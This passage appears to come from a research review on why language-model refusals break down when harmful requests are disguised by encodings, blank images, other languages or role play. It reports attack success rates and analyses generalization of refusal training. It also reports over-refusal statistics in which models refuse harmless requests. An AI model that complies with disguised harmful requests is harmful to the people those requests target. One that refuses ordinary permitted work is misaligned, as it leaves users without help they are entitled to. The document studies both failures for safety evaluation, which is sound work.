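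A consistency score can mislead too. Pan and colleagues calculated one from each model's safety scores in 24 formats:

consistency = e^(−5σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of those scores. A model that is equally safe in every format gets 1. The highest consistency among their eleven models, 0.83, belonged to Unified-IO 2, which was also the least safe, with an average safety score of 0.30 out of 1. It was consistent because it was unsafe in every format. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost as consistent, at 0.82, with a safety score of 0.78. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting consistency across equivalent requests alongside ordinary benchmark results, which would separate these two models.

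### Rewriting requests in plain English

If a model refuses reliably in one column of the grid, a developer can try to move every request into that column. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail, a protective layer around a model, that does this. A language model first rewrites the input as a plain English instruction without answering it. The protected model then responds to the rewritten version. If it refuses, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, the protected model answers the original input.

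They tested the guardrail on GPT-4o, which also did the rewriting, with the two image formats that had most often defeated it.

| System | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| With the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |
| With NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit | 7% | 42% |

The result helps explain why GPT-4o had failed. GPT-4o could extract the content of most of these inputs and would refuse that content in plain English, but it often failed to do both in one pass. The guardrail does the two steps in sequence, so the composition happens outside the network, much as it does in the harnesses that Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab studied.

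The low rate of false refusals is less certain. The harmless set contained 90 everyday requests, such as help with writing or debugging, each in two image formats. Harmless requests about weapons or drugs would have been a harder test, since the model might refuse them even in plain English. The guardrail also needs up to three model responses per request, and it can miss a harmful request if the rewriting removes what made it harmful.

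Broomfield and colleagues compared six models without a guardrail and found that they differed widely in how often they refused the same harmless requests. GPT-4o refused 13 percent, Claude 3 Haiku 47 percent, GPT-4o mini 64 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 69 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the lowest rate of harmful replies, at 13 percent, so a ranking based on harmful requests alone would have put it first despite its frequent refusals of harmless ones.

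### The harm gap

Claude v1.3's refusal of a harmless role-play request has already shown why a test needs harmless requests in the same format. As a formula, the harm gap is

Δ = r_harmful − r_harmless,

where each r is the percentage of requests that the model refuses. The gap is 100 points for a perfect model and 0 for a model whose refusals have nothing to do with harm. Medical statisticians use the same quantity, under the name of Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests.

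*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven earlier papers on disguised requests and found that nine had not tested any harmless content in disguise. Wei and colleagues used one harmless control request. Only one of the eleven papers reported a false refusal rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones matched by theme, so that a model could not separate the two sets by subject. They sent each request first in plain English and then in an encoding that replaces some letters with near-identical ones from another alphabet. The encoded version also included a short template announcing the encoding. All figures here are percentages of requests refused, and gaps are in percentage points.

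| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Encoded: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

When requests are written in plain English, Llama refuses 92 percent of harmful ones and answers most harmless ones. Under the encoding, it refuses 99 percent of both, so its refusals no longer depend on whether a request is harmful. A benchmark containing only harmful requests would show this as an improvement from 92 to 99 percent.

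Such a benchmark could barely distinguish the four models. Their refusal rates on encoded harmful requests differ by at most 8 points, and four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points in a test this size. Their refusal rates on encoded harmless requests differ by as much as 69 points.

The refusal rate on harmful requests can be a misleading measure of safety by itself. Under the encoding, Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 38 to 91 percent, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1 to 63 percent. The harm gap fell by 9 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

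Failure to read the text does not explain these results. In a later run, the models decoded 88 to 98 percent of the harmful requests in this encoding. They decoded the harmless requests about equally well, except for Tülu, which did 10 points worse on them.

### Separating the encoding from the template

Unlike the plain requests, the encoded ones had altered letters and a template. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues put the same template around unaltered text.

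On Llama, most of the drop in the harm gap came from the template, which by itself cut the gap from 83 to 16 points and raised refusals of harmless requests from 10 to 83 percent. (This was a separate run, so the starting gap differs slightly from the table.) Altering the letters then removed the remaining 16 points. On Qwen, most of the drop came from the letters. The gap was 82 points in plain English, 80 with the template, and 55 after the letters were changed too. Tülu lost 28 points to the template and another 9 to the letters, although the second loss was within the margin of error. On Mistral, the two changes had opposite effects on the gap.

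A single format can thus combine several features, and models differ in which feature they respond to. Llama seems to have reacted largely to the statement that the text was encoded. If the researchers had compared only the plain and encoded versions, they would have attributed the reaction to the encoded text itself.

Llama kept part of its harm gap under a different encoding, which uses bold mathematical letters. It refused 59 percent of harmful requests and 41 percent of harmless ones, a gap of 18 points. Qwen kept a gap of 77 points, close to its gap in plain English. Mistral could not read this encoding and refused everything, so its gap is meaningless. Llama's complete loss of the gap under the earlier encoding was therefore specific to that combination of model and encoding, and does not show that encodings in general destroy the gap.

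The harm gap measures how far a model's verdicts depend on harm, but researchers also need the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests to see what kind of mistakes it makes. In the run that compared the encodings, Tülu had similar gaps for lookalike letters (42 points) and bold ones (38 points) but made different errors. With lookalike letters, it refused 93 percent of harmful requests and 51 percent of harmless ones, so most of its errors were false refusals. With bold letters, it refused 44 percent of harmful requests and 6 percent of harmless ones, so most of its errors were failures to refuse. More safety training might improve its behaviour with bold letters and worsen it with lookalike ones.

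### Refusal through three stages of training

The four models differ in both data and training methods, so comparing their scores cannot show what training does. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers published their post-training method and released the model after each stage: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions in plain English and with lookalike letters.

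| After this stage | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: gap | Encoded: harmful | Encoded: harmless | Encoded: gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100 | 45 | 55 | 99 | 79 | 20 | 35 |
| Preference training | 96 | 17 | 79 | 90 | 61 | 29 | 50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96 | 16 | 80 | 94 | 48 | 46 | 34 |

From the first version to the last, the gap grew by 25 points in plain English and 26 under the encoding. Training improved refusal by nearly the same amount in both formats, so the shortfall (the plain gap minus the encoded one) only fell from 35 points to 34.

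Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false refusals, which fell by 29 points in plain English and 31 under the encoding. Tülu's training data included harmless requests chosen to reduce over-refusal, and their effect evidently carried over to encoded text. This doesn't show that the ability to recognize harm also carried over, because the refusal rate for harmful requests started near 100 percent and could hardly rise. We also can't tell from these rates whether the training data contained similar encodings.

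The shortfall widened to 50 points after preference training, which helped mostly in plain English, then narrowed after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues warn that differences below about 15 points are unreliable with 100 requests per condition, so these intermediate changes are barely large enough to interpret. The overall growth of the encoded gap is better supported, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 38 points.

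A test with only harmful requests would have missed all of this, because refusals of encoded harmful requests went from 99 to 94 percent, a change of five requests that could be due to chance. Testing only the encoded format would also have been misleading. In an earlier analysis, before they had results for plain English, Zhang and colleagues saw false refusals of encoded requests falling and concluded that training was gradually repairing the encoded format. They withdrew that conclusion when the plain English results showed false refusals falling there too.

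### Which harmless requests to use

The models in the encoding experiments have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger ones. Some larger commercial models show a related problem with an even simpler change of format. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank white image to every written request, so the image contained no information about what the user wanted.

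With the image attached, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 12 percent. The rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 12 to 46 percent. The image also reduced Claude's harmful replies on a comparable set of harmful requests from 18 percent to none. Attaching an image seems to have lowered the model's threshold for refusing.

However, Claude refused 2 percent of neutral instructions both with and without the image. An experimenter who used these as the harmless requests would have concluded that the image did not make Claude refuse more of them. The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones closely enough for a change in the refusal threshold to affect them.

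Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often when the blank image was black instead of white. People may attach images more often to risky requests, but that wouldn't justify this difference, because a sensible policy based on it would treat all blank images alike. The effect of adding a blank image also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, while the rate of harmful replies from Pixtral 12B, an open model, rose from 48 to 81 percent.

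### Do the effects of format add up?

A grid also allows researchers to test whether two features of a request act independently. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, did this for language and national setting. They took 670 harmful tasks that mention particular institutions or places and wrote each in four versions: in English or Korean, with American or Korean details. A score S from 0 to 100 measured how much harmful content the replies contained. If language and setting act independently, switching from English to Korean should change the score by the same amount in both settings, and the interaction

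I = (S_English,US − S_Korean,US) − (S_English,Korea − S_Korean,Korea)

should be zero.

It differed reliably from zero for two of the 14 models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, by 7.7 and 7.0 points. In both, Korean details reduced the effect of the Korean language. For the other twelve, the data neither rule out nor establish simple addition. A developer could predict performance on a combination from tests of its parts if the effects add up, but would need to test the combination itself if they interact.

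Lee and colleagues found that harm scores were about 10 points lower on average in Korean, contrary to many earlier findings that translation weakens refusal. Over-refusal explains part of the drop, since models also refused harmless Korean requests more often, in some cases about twice as often. But 12 of the 14 models produced less harmful content in Korean even among the requests they answered.

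Most of the effect also depended on the style of the request. The original tasks used role play and other persuasive framing, which the task writers had refined against English-centred models. When Lee and colleagues rewrote the tasks as short, direct requests, the average difference between the languages shrank to about 1 point. Five open models now complied 6 points more often in Korean than in English, while leading closed models still complied less often in Korean. A comparison between two languages can therefore reverse when another feature of the request changes.

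### What refusal rates leave open

All of these measurements depend on deciding what counts as a refusal, which is difficult. Zhang and colleagues told their AI judge to count irrelevant replies and replies that only repeated the request as refusals. Two other AI models checked a sample from the encoding experiments and labeled about half or more of the replies the judge had counted as refusals as repetitions or irrelevant replies. Leaving out the repetitions hardly changed the harm gap for the lookalike letters, but it changed the gap for two other encodings so much that the researchers set most of those results aside. A judge meant to detect harmful replies did worse, flagging 61 to 70 percent of replies to plain harmless requests.

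A reply can also begin with a refusal and then supply the harmful material. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment that changes the language of one component of a request at a time. To handle such replies, the experiment uses separate labels for declining and for giving usable harmful content, and a single reply can receive both.

Even with perfect labels, the collapse of Llama's harm gap could have two explanations. The encoding may make the model more inclined to refuse every request, by the same amount. Because a refusal rate cannot exceed 100 percent, refusals of harmless requests could then rise from 10 percent to 99, while refusals of harmful ones, already at 92 percent, could rise only slightly. The gap would disappear even though the model still distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Alternatively, the encoding may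 have damaged the model's ability to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues could not tell which had happened, because all four models refused nearly all encoded harmful requests. A test would need a model that refuses these requests less often, or a graded measure of how strongly the model is inclined to refuse.

They also fitted a probe to the models' activations on plain requests and applied it to the encoded versions, where it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. But the probe had been trained on plain versions of the same requests, so it could succeed by recognizing individual requests instead of harm. When they tested it on requests it had not been trained on, its score fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was below its score on plain text in every model, and they withdrew the original result. The lower scores suggest that the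 encoding weakens the models' representation of harm, but they did not claim to have shown this, since they had 100 requests of each type and ran no experiment that altered the activations.

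## First view: the safety data do not cover enough formats

One explanation for these failures is that refusal training includes too few formats. NVIDIA's safety set for Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, contains requests in seven languages. A model would earn the same reward on such data whether it learned to refuse harmful requests only in those languages or in any form, so training gives it no reason to learn the broader rule. On this view, refusal fails in formats where the model was never trained to refuse, and enough varied examples would fix it.

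If this is right, fixing the problem is fairly ordinary work. Developers know how to write safety examples, and software can easily translate or encode the ones they already have. *aiXamine* takes a similar view of current safety training and compares it to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones.

There is direct evidence that, as this view predicts, a model can learn a format without learning to refuse in it. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, trained Llama 3 8B on harmless examples in an artificial form of text. The model then solved school mathematics problems almost as well in that form as in ordinary text, but it replied harmfully to 40.3 percent of harmful requests in that form, compared with 1.7 percent in ordinary text. The researchers did not test whether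 adding refusals in the new form to the training data would fix this.

Evidence that more varied safety data helps is mixed. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that safety training on one kind of altered prompt transferred little to other kinds, while training on a mixture worked across all the kinds tested. Other studies look at guard models, separate classifiers that screen requests and replies. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that removing records of AI agents carrying out tasks from a guard's training data lowered its scores on two benchmarks by about 4 points. But *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that more diverse safety data reliably helped guards detect some kinds of misbehaviour and had little or negative effect on others. So it matters which examples a developer adds, and it would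 help to know in advance which inputs training on a given dataset will help with.

### Which inputs a dataset can reach

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) answers this question for a learner that generalizes only by substitution. Such a learner treats two pieces of input as interchangeable once it has seen them produce the same results in enough contexts.

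The definition starts from pairs of training inputs that are identical except in one place, where one input has the fragment a and the other has a′. The two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if

1. the training data contain at least k such pairs, and
2. the two inputs in every such pair have the same output.

The number k measures the strength of the evidence. With k = 1, a single shared context is enough to make two fragments interchangeable.

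The next step is to draw a graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some of them. Every possible input is a point, including inputs that never occur in training. A line joins two inputs if replacing a fragment with a k-equivalent one turns the first into the second. This is the substitution graph. The k-coverage of a dataset D is

Cover_k(D) = every input that a path in the graph connects to some input in D.

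The learner can follow the path from an input inside the coverage back to a training example and give the same answer, but it has no basis for answering an input outside the coverage. Coverage depends only on the data, so researchers can compute it before they train a model.

Chang and colleagues do not discuss refusal, but their definition applies easily if we treat an input as a content and a format, and the output as the verdict. Suppose the safety data contain ten requests in both English and Korean, each with the same verdict in both languages. English and Korean are then 10-equivalent. If an eleventh request appears only in English, a line connects it to its Korean version, so the Korean version is covered. If instead the Korean examples are all different requests from the English ones, the two languages have no shared contexts, and the English requests stay uncovered in Korean, however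 many Korean examples there are.

This makes NVIDIA's machine translations look more useful, because the same request in seven languages is the kind of evidence from which a model learns to treat the languages as interchangeable.

Refusal probably needs more shared contexts than most tasks because it has only two outcomes. If half the requests are harmful and a model's decisions in two formats are unrelated, the decisions will still match on any one request half the time, but on all of ten requests only about once in a thousand. The shared requests must also include matched harmless ones, as in testing, or a rule of refusing everything would fit them equally well.

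### The two-hop experiment

To find out whether real networks behave like this ideal learner, Chang and colleagues built a task that offers no way to generalize except substitution. Each input is a sequence of three symbols from a vocabulary of 50, and the answer is

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

Both functions are random tables, with no arithmetic or other regularity to exploit. f₁ maps the first two symbols to an intermediate value, and f₂ combines that value with the third symbol. Two pairs (x₁, x₂) with the same intermediate value are interchangeable, but the network can learn this only from examples in which both pairs give the same answers with the same third symbols.

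They trained a small GPT-2-style Transformer from scratch on 10,000 examples and sorted new test inputs by the largest k at which each was still covered. Accuracy rose with k, and over 50,000 passes through the data the network learned better-supported inputs earlier. On inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, no matter how long training lasted.

One shared context was enough in theory but not in practice. With 5,000 examples, the training set already covered every test input built from familiar steps at k = 1, yet the network needed around 20,000 examples to get them all right. Pruthi and colleagues saw something similar with sequences of functions. Accuracy reached only about 80 percent even when every test sequence had an equivalent in training, partly because some sequences had very few equivalents.

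Chang and colleagues also examined the network's internal activations. Pairs of symbols with the same intermediate value produced similar activations, which clustered more tightly when the pairs shared more contexts. Outside the coverage, the activations did not cluster at all. In this task, then, the data determined both the network's outputs and whether it formed a common representation of equivalent inputs.

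The data requirement grows quickly. For a vocabulary of n symbols, Chang and colleagues proved that a learner of this kind needs a number of examples proportional to about n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the vocabulary requires nearly five times as many examples. It hardly changed as model size increased from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models needed about as much data as small ones.

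Writing out intermediate steps reduced the requirement. On a three-step task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76 when the models produced each intermediate value before the answer. Broomfield and colleagues' guardrail similarly rewrites a request in plain English before producing a verdict.

Another variant of the task was hard even with nearly complete data. In this variant x₂ affects the answer twice, once through f₁ and once directly, so two pairs with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they also share x₂. The network formed a separate representation for each value of x₂. After 36,000 passes over most of the possible combinations, it reached 96 percent accuracy but still had no representation shared across those values. Requests to a chat assistant have a somewhat similar structure, because the language of a request determines both how the model must read it and which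 language the reply should be in. A refusal in Korean is a different string of tokens from a refusal in English, even though the decision is the same. Models may learn refusal separately for each language for this reason, but a task with random tables cannot show that they do.

These experiments used small models, one-symbol answers and no pretraining, and they deliberately removed other ways to generalize. Chang and colleagues mention one that matters here, which is that a learner might discover that some part of the input never affects the output. A model that had learned that the format never affects whether to refuse would refuse correctly far outside the coverage. Coverage limits learning by substitution, but a large pretrained model may have other methods.

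### Connected examples

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built families of tasks from a fixed set of modules, which were matrices of weights. Each task combined a few modules into a function for the network to imitate. They trained feedforward networks, which are plain stacks of layers, on some combinations and tested them on the others.

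With enough training tasks and a large enough network, performance on the new combinations was nearly perfect. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can represent the whole family with a number of neurons that grows linearly with the number of modules, whereas memorizing every combination would take exponentially many. The proof does not show that training will find such a solution.

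Every module had to appear somewhere in the training tasks, and the modules had to be connected, so that no group of them appeared only with one another. If two groups never mix in training, several ways of combining them fit the training data equally well, and the right one cannot be determined from the data. A safety dataset that covered chemical weapons only in English and fraud only in Korean would have this defect, even though it included both harms and both languages.

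How often each module appeared also mattered. A few very common modules did no harm, but rare ones made results noticeably worse. If safety data behave similarly, the problem is how rarely the other formats occur, not the large share of English itself.

### Variety and quantity

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to identify two properties of a picture, such as an object's colour and shape, and held out some combinations of the two. They separated the effect of the number of examples from that of the variety of combinations.

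In the simplest setting, each property had three values, and each value appeared in training with two values of the other property. The classifiers were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy dropped by 27 to 95 percent on new ones. The drop was much larger for some properties than for others. In one dataset, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by around 78 percent when the digits appeared in new colours, while in another, accuracy on orientation fell by only 3 percent. If anything, these figures understate the drops, because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to pick the best version of each model.

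In an even sparser setting, they gave the classifiers four times as many pictures of the same combinations. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 percent lower than on familiar ones. Adding new combinations or new values worked much better. Redhardt and colleagues scaled up the number of distinct tasks rather than the number of examples per task, so their title does not contradict this.

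The representations inside the classifiers changed as the share of combinations in training increased.

| Combinations in training | Representation | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Accidental features that identify the properties poorly | Chance |
| About 25 to 75% | Both properties are readable, but not cleanly separate | 60 to 80% |
| Over 75% | Each property contributes its own vector, and the vectors add up | Above 90% on most datasets |

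The last row describes linear factorization, in which the vector for each input is the sum of one vector per part. For a request with content c and format f, this would mean

v(c, f) = a_c + b_f.

If this holds exactly, three known combinations determine a fourth. For example,

v(fraud, Korean) = v(fraud, English) + v(weapons, Korean) − v(weapons, English).

A linear classifier's scores obey the same equation. Suppose a score of 1 means refuse and 0 means answer, and the classifier scores the three combinations on the right-hand side correctly. Its score for a harmful fraud request in Korean must then be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the fraud question is harmless, the score is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Both scores are correct, even though the classifier was not trained on any fraud questions in Korean.

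Uselis and colleagues proved that with such representations, two combinations per value are enough to learn a classifier that is right about every other combination. They assume that the vectors for different values are as independent of one another as mathematically possible, and note that this assumption fails when there are too many values for the available dimensions.

Real training may need more than two. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators to draw shapes in given colours, varying the combinations while keeping the total number of images about the same. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, the generators drew about 40 percent of new combinations correctly. With four colours they got between 59 and 100 percent right, and with six or more they got all of them right. Adding more images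 per combination did not consistently help. Variety did not always help either. When the task was to draw a given number of a given shape, the generators drew the right shape only 10 percent of the time, even after training on three quarters of the combinations.

### An illustration with 400 cells

Suppose 20 types of harm and 20 formats form a grid of 400 cells, each containing one harmful request and one matched harmless request. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the choice of training cells matters.

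| Training cells | Number filled | Cells that substitution can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Every harm in plain English only | 20 | 20 |
| Two formats per harm and two harms per format, linked in a ring | 40 | 400 if two shared requests are enough evidence, 40 if it takes three |
| Ten separate blocks, each with two harms in the same two formats | 40 | 40 |
| Every harm in plain English, and five of them in all formats | 115 | 400 if ten shared requests are enough evidence |

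Text-only training fills one column of the grid, so the learner cannot reach other formats by substitution. The ring puts harm 1 in formats 1 and 2, harm 2 in formats 2 and 3, and so on, until harm 20 is in formats 20 and 1. It needs only 20 more cells than text-only training and links every format to every other. But each link is weak because neighbouring formats share only one type of harm, so just two requests connect them.

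Under linear factorization, the ring would be sufficient without stronger links, because its 40 cells determine the vectors for all 400 cells. The ten blocks would still fail, even though they also use each harm and each format twice, because nothing in the data relates the formats in one block to the harms in another. Redhardt and colleagues' second condition rules out this defect.

The last design is closest to what a developer might do in practice, which is to write all the examples in English and then translate or encode some of them. It fills less than a third of the grid, and every pair of formats shares ten requests.

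The number of cells a real model would need is uncertain. The ring's 40 cells are 10 percent of the grid, and Uselis and colleagues' classifiers learned only accidental features when trained on 10 percent of combinations. Six formats per harm, the number that worked in Sethi and colleagues' experiments with colours and shapes, would require 120 cells. Uselis and colleagues found strongly linear representations at 75 percent, which would be 300 cells.

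A random selection can also work in theory. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, considered tasks with T steps and D options for each step. They proved that with at least 98 percent probability, an ideal learner can master all D^T tasks after training on

D ln(100DT)

tasks picked at random. For two steps with 20 options each, that is 166 of the 400 tasks. For five steps it is only 185 of 3.2 million. The ideal learner has unlimited examples of each training task, however, and it sees some worked examples of every new one. A chat assistant has to decide on a request without either advantage.

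### New formats and chosen gaps

One objection is that the list of possible formats is endless. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues formally that if a text is forbidden, any reversible rewriting of it must be forbidden too, because a user who knows the rewriting can undo it. A format that comes into use after training has no safety examples, and the coverage results don't apply to it because they assume that every format appears somewhere in the training data.

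Many new formats are combinations of familiar features, though, and these may be manageable. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with 64 robot tasks, each combining several instructions. Training on tasks that included each instruction at least once was not enough. But training on 16 tasks, chosen to include the relevant pairs of instructions, gave a success rate of 78.2 percent on the remaining tasks, compared with 78.6 percent overall after training on all 64. For refusal, ten languages, four modalities and five settings (such as a single message or a conversation of several turns) make 200 combined formats, and a well-chosen set of 50 can include every pair of features. Such a set could still miss a format that causes trouble only when three features coincide.

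Attackers make the problem harder because they look for the gaps. A model that refuses correctly in 99 percent of the 400 cells still fails in four, and someone who tries enough formats will find them. Average accuracy, which most of these experiments report, is therefore too lenient a measure for refusal. Abedsoltan and colleagues found that a model trained on nearly all the tasks may still fail on the rest if an adversary picks the training tasks. Attackers do not usually pick a developer's training data, but a developer who collects whatever formats are convenient could accidentally leave a similar gap.

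Missing data also do not explain why models err in a particular direction. Chang and colleagues' networks performed at chance on inputs outside the coverage of their training data. Llama 3.1 8B, however, refused nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' requests in lookalike letters, harmful or not. A lack of examples might explain why its decisions stopped depending on whether a request was harmful, but something else must have made it refuse.

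The best reply to the objection about endless formats is that a few examples can be enough, but this depends on how the model represents requests. If harm and format contribute separate vectors, a developer needs only a few connected examples per format. If the format has no effect on the part of the representation that controls refusal, a new format needs no examples. Adding more formats to the safety data does not guarantee either representation. In Uselis and colleagues' experiments, the representation that makes a few examples enough appeared only after training on most of the combinations, when few were left to generalize to.

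Pretraining might avoid this circularity by supplying the representation before refusal training begins. Uselis and colleagues tested large pretrained image models, including CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. They trained classifiers on the models' representations. With only two training combinations per property value, the best model in each dataset identified at least one property in new combinations with over 90 percent accuracy, but did worse on others. The representations were partly linear, and generalization still improved when the classifiers were trained on more combinations. Language models have been trained on far more translated and reformatted text than safety data contain, so they could start from a similar or better position. Experiments that add safety examples in new formats test how much this pretraining helps.

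Separate representations of the parts may not be enough if later layers do not preserve them. Redhardt and colleagues found that networks generalized best when a linear probe could read the modules from their hidden layers. In some of their experiments, the input itself listed the modules, but the networks that failed to generalize had lost this information by the deeper layers.

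## Second view: harm is not represented independently of format

On this view, refusal fails in new formats because models do not encode harm separately from format, so no number of examples in one format can determine which requests the model refuses in another. Many refusal rules would fit a set of safety examples in plain English, and which one the model learns depends partly on where the activations for different requests lie relative to one another. A rule learned from English also works in Korean if harm changes the activations in the same way in every format, but if harm changes them differently in Korean, the English examples don't show where the boundary between refusing and complying should be.

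This view could explain why models err in a particular direction, which missing data alone could not. A format might move activations the same way harm does, making the model refuse harmless requests too, or the opposite way, making it comply with harmful ones.

### What generalization requires of a representation

In 2025 Uselis, Dittadi and Oh proved that linear factorization is enough for a classifier to generalize from a few combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), they instead assume that a model generalizes to every combination and work out what its representations must look like.

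In their setting, a fixed encoder turns each input into a vector, and a linear readout uses that vector to identify the value of each part. Researchers may retrain the readout on different sets of combinations. Successful generalization has three requirements. Divisibility requires that, for every combination of values, there be some vector the readout would classify as that combination. Transferability requires that a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all the others correctly. Stability requires that readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

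The theorem covers parts with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. If all three requirements hold, the representation must be linearly factorized, and the changes that different parts make must be orthogonal (at right angles) to each other. The result applies to two families of training sets. For k parts, the first family contains every set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of all combinations. The second contains every set made up of a starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in one part.

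With only two parts, harm and format, both families amount to training on three of the four cells. Under the theorem, the four vectors must form a rectangle, with harm varying along one side and format along the other.

When a straight boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent settles on the one with the widest margin. If the training set omits the harmful Korean request, the harmful English request is the only harmful example, so the margin extends exactly as far as that request. If the training set omits the harmful English request instead, the margin extends exactly as far as the Korean one. Stability requires the same boundary in both cases, so the two harmful requests must be equally far from it, and changing the language must move a request parallel to the boundary. The same reasoning applies to the two harmless requests and to the boundary between the languages,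 so the four requests must form a rectangle.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that sums of orthogonal parts are enough for generalization in this setting. If the vectors for harmful and harmless requests in English and Korean form a rectangle, a classifier for harm needs training in only one language. The widest-margin boundary between a harmful and a harmless English request is perpendicular to the line joining them. In a rectangle, switching to Korean moves both requests parallel to that boundary, so they stay on the correct sides. In a slanted parallelogram, each vector is still the sum of a harm part and a language part, but switching to Korean also shifts both requests perpendicular to the boundary, which can put one on the wrong side. Linear factorization without right angles therefore still requires examples in the new format.

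The theorem supports the second view less directly than the paper's title suggests. It requires success after training on every permitted set, while a developer needs success only after training on the one they use. Uselis and colleagues also construct non-additive representations from which linear classifiers can still identify every part of every combination, though training on only some of the combinations may not find those classifiers.

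Refusal also doesn't require the full structure described in the theorem. A system that discarded the format before deciding whether to refuse could still refuse perfectly, even though the English and Korean versions of a request would have the same vector and so there would be no rectangle. Under its assumptions, the theorem shows that orthogonal sums guarantee generalization, and that without them some permitted training set will produce errors or unstable predictions.

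### How closely real networks come

Uselis and colleagues measured how far pretrained image models meet these conditions. They tested CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from pictures without captions. Their test pictures showed animals, simple shapes and other objects in systematically varied colours, sizes and positions. To estimate the vector for a value such as "red", they averaged the vectors of all pictures with that value. After removing information unrelated to the varied properties, they computed what share of the variation in the pictures' vectors could be explained by adding these averages together.

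The sums explained between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. The requirement that different properties have orthogonal directions was closer to being met. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.09 to 0.12, where 0 means orthogonal, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10 percent of the combinations and tested them on others. Accuracy was higher for models in which a sum of vectors explained more of the variation. This is a correlation across models that also differ in other ways, and the study tested visual properties such as colour, not harm. The study does show that very large training sets have not produced fully factored representations.

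Addition is only one way to combine parts. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, use a measure that permits others. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves how things combine. For a network, this means that the representation of a whole expression can be computed from the representations of its parts by a fixed rule. An and Du measure the departure from this as

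HE = average distance between Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂) and Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂),

where Φ gives the network's vector for an expression, ∘ joins two expressions, and ⋆ is a rule that a small auxiliary model learns. The homomorphism error, HE, is zero if the rule always predicts the whole exactly.

They trained small Transformers from scratch on commands like those in SCAN and tested them on longer ones. Inserting meaningless words into the training commands raised the error for modifiers such as "twice" from about 0.002 to 0.012, while accuracy on the longer commands fell from about 47 to 42 percent. Across the noise levels, a curve predicting accuracy from this error had an R² of 0.73. Adding layers changed neither the error nor the accuracy much.

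An and Du then held the data fixed and added the error to the training loss as a penalty. The error fell, and accuracy on new commands rose significantly (p = 0.023). This is the most direct evidence here that changing the representation can improve generalization without new data.

An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the auxiliary model receives both of those vectors during penalized training. It could therefore predict the vector for "jump twice" by averaging them, regardless of what the network had learned about composition. The penalty may have helped for some other reason, such as discouraging extreme activations.

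### Three ways a format can interfere

A two-dimensional example shows how a format could disrupt refusal. Suppose the horizontal axis is the refusal axis, and the model refuses any request that scores above 0.5 on it. Harmless requests in plain English score 0, and harm adds 1. The vertical axis represents the format, with plain English at 0 and a new format at 1.

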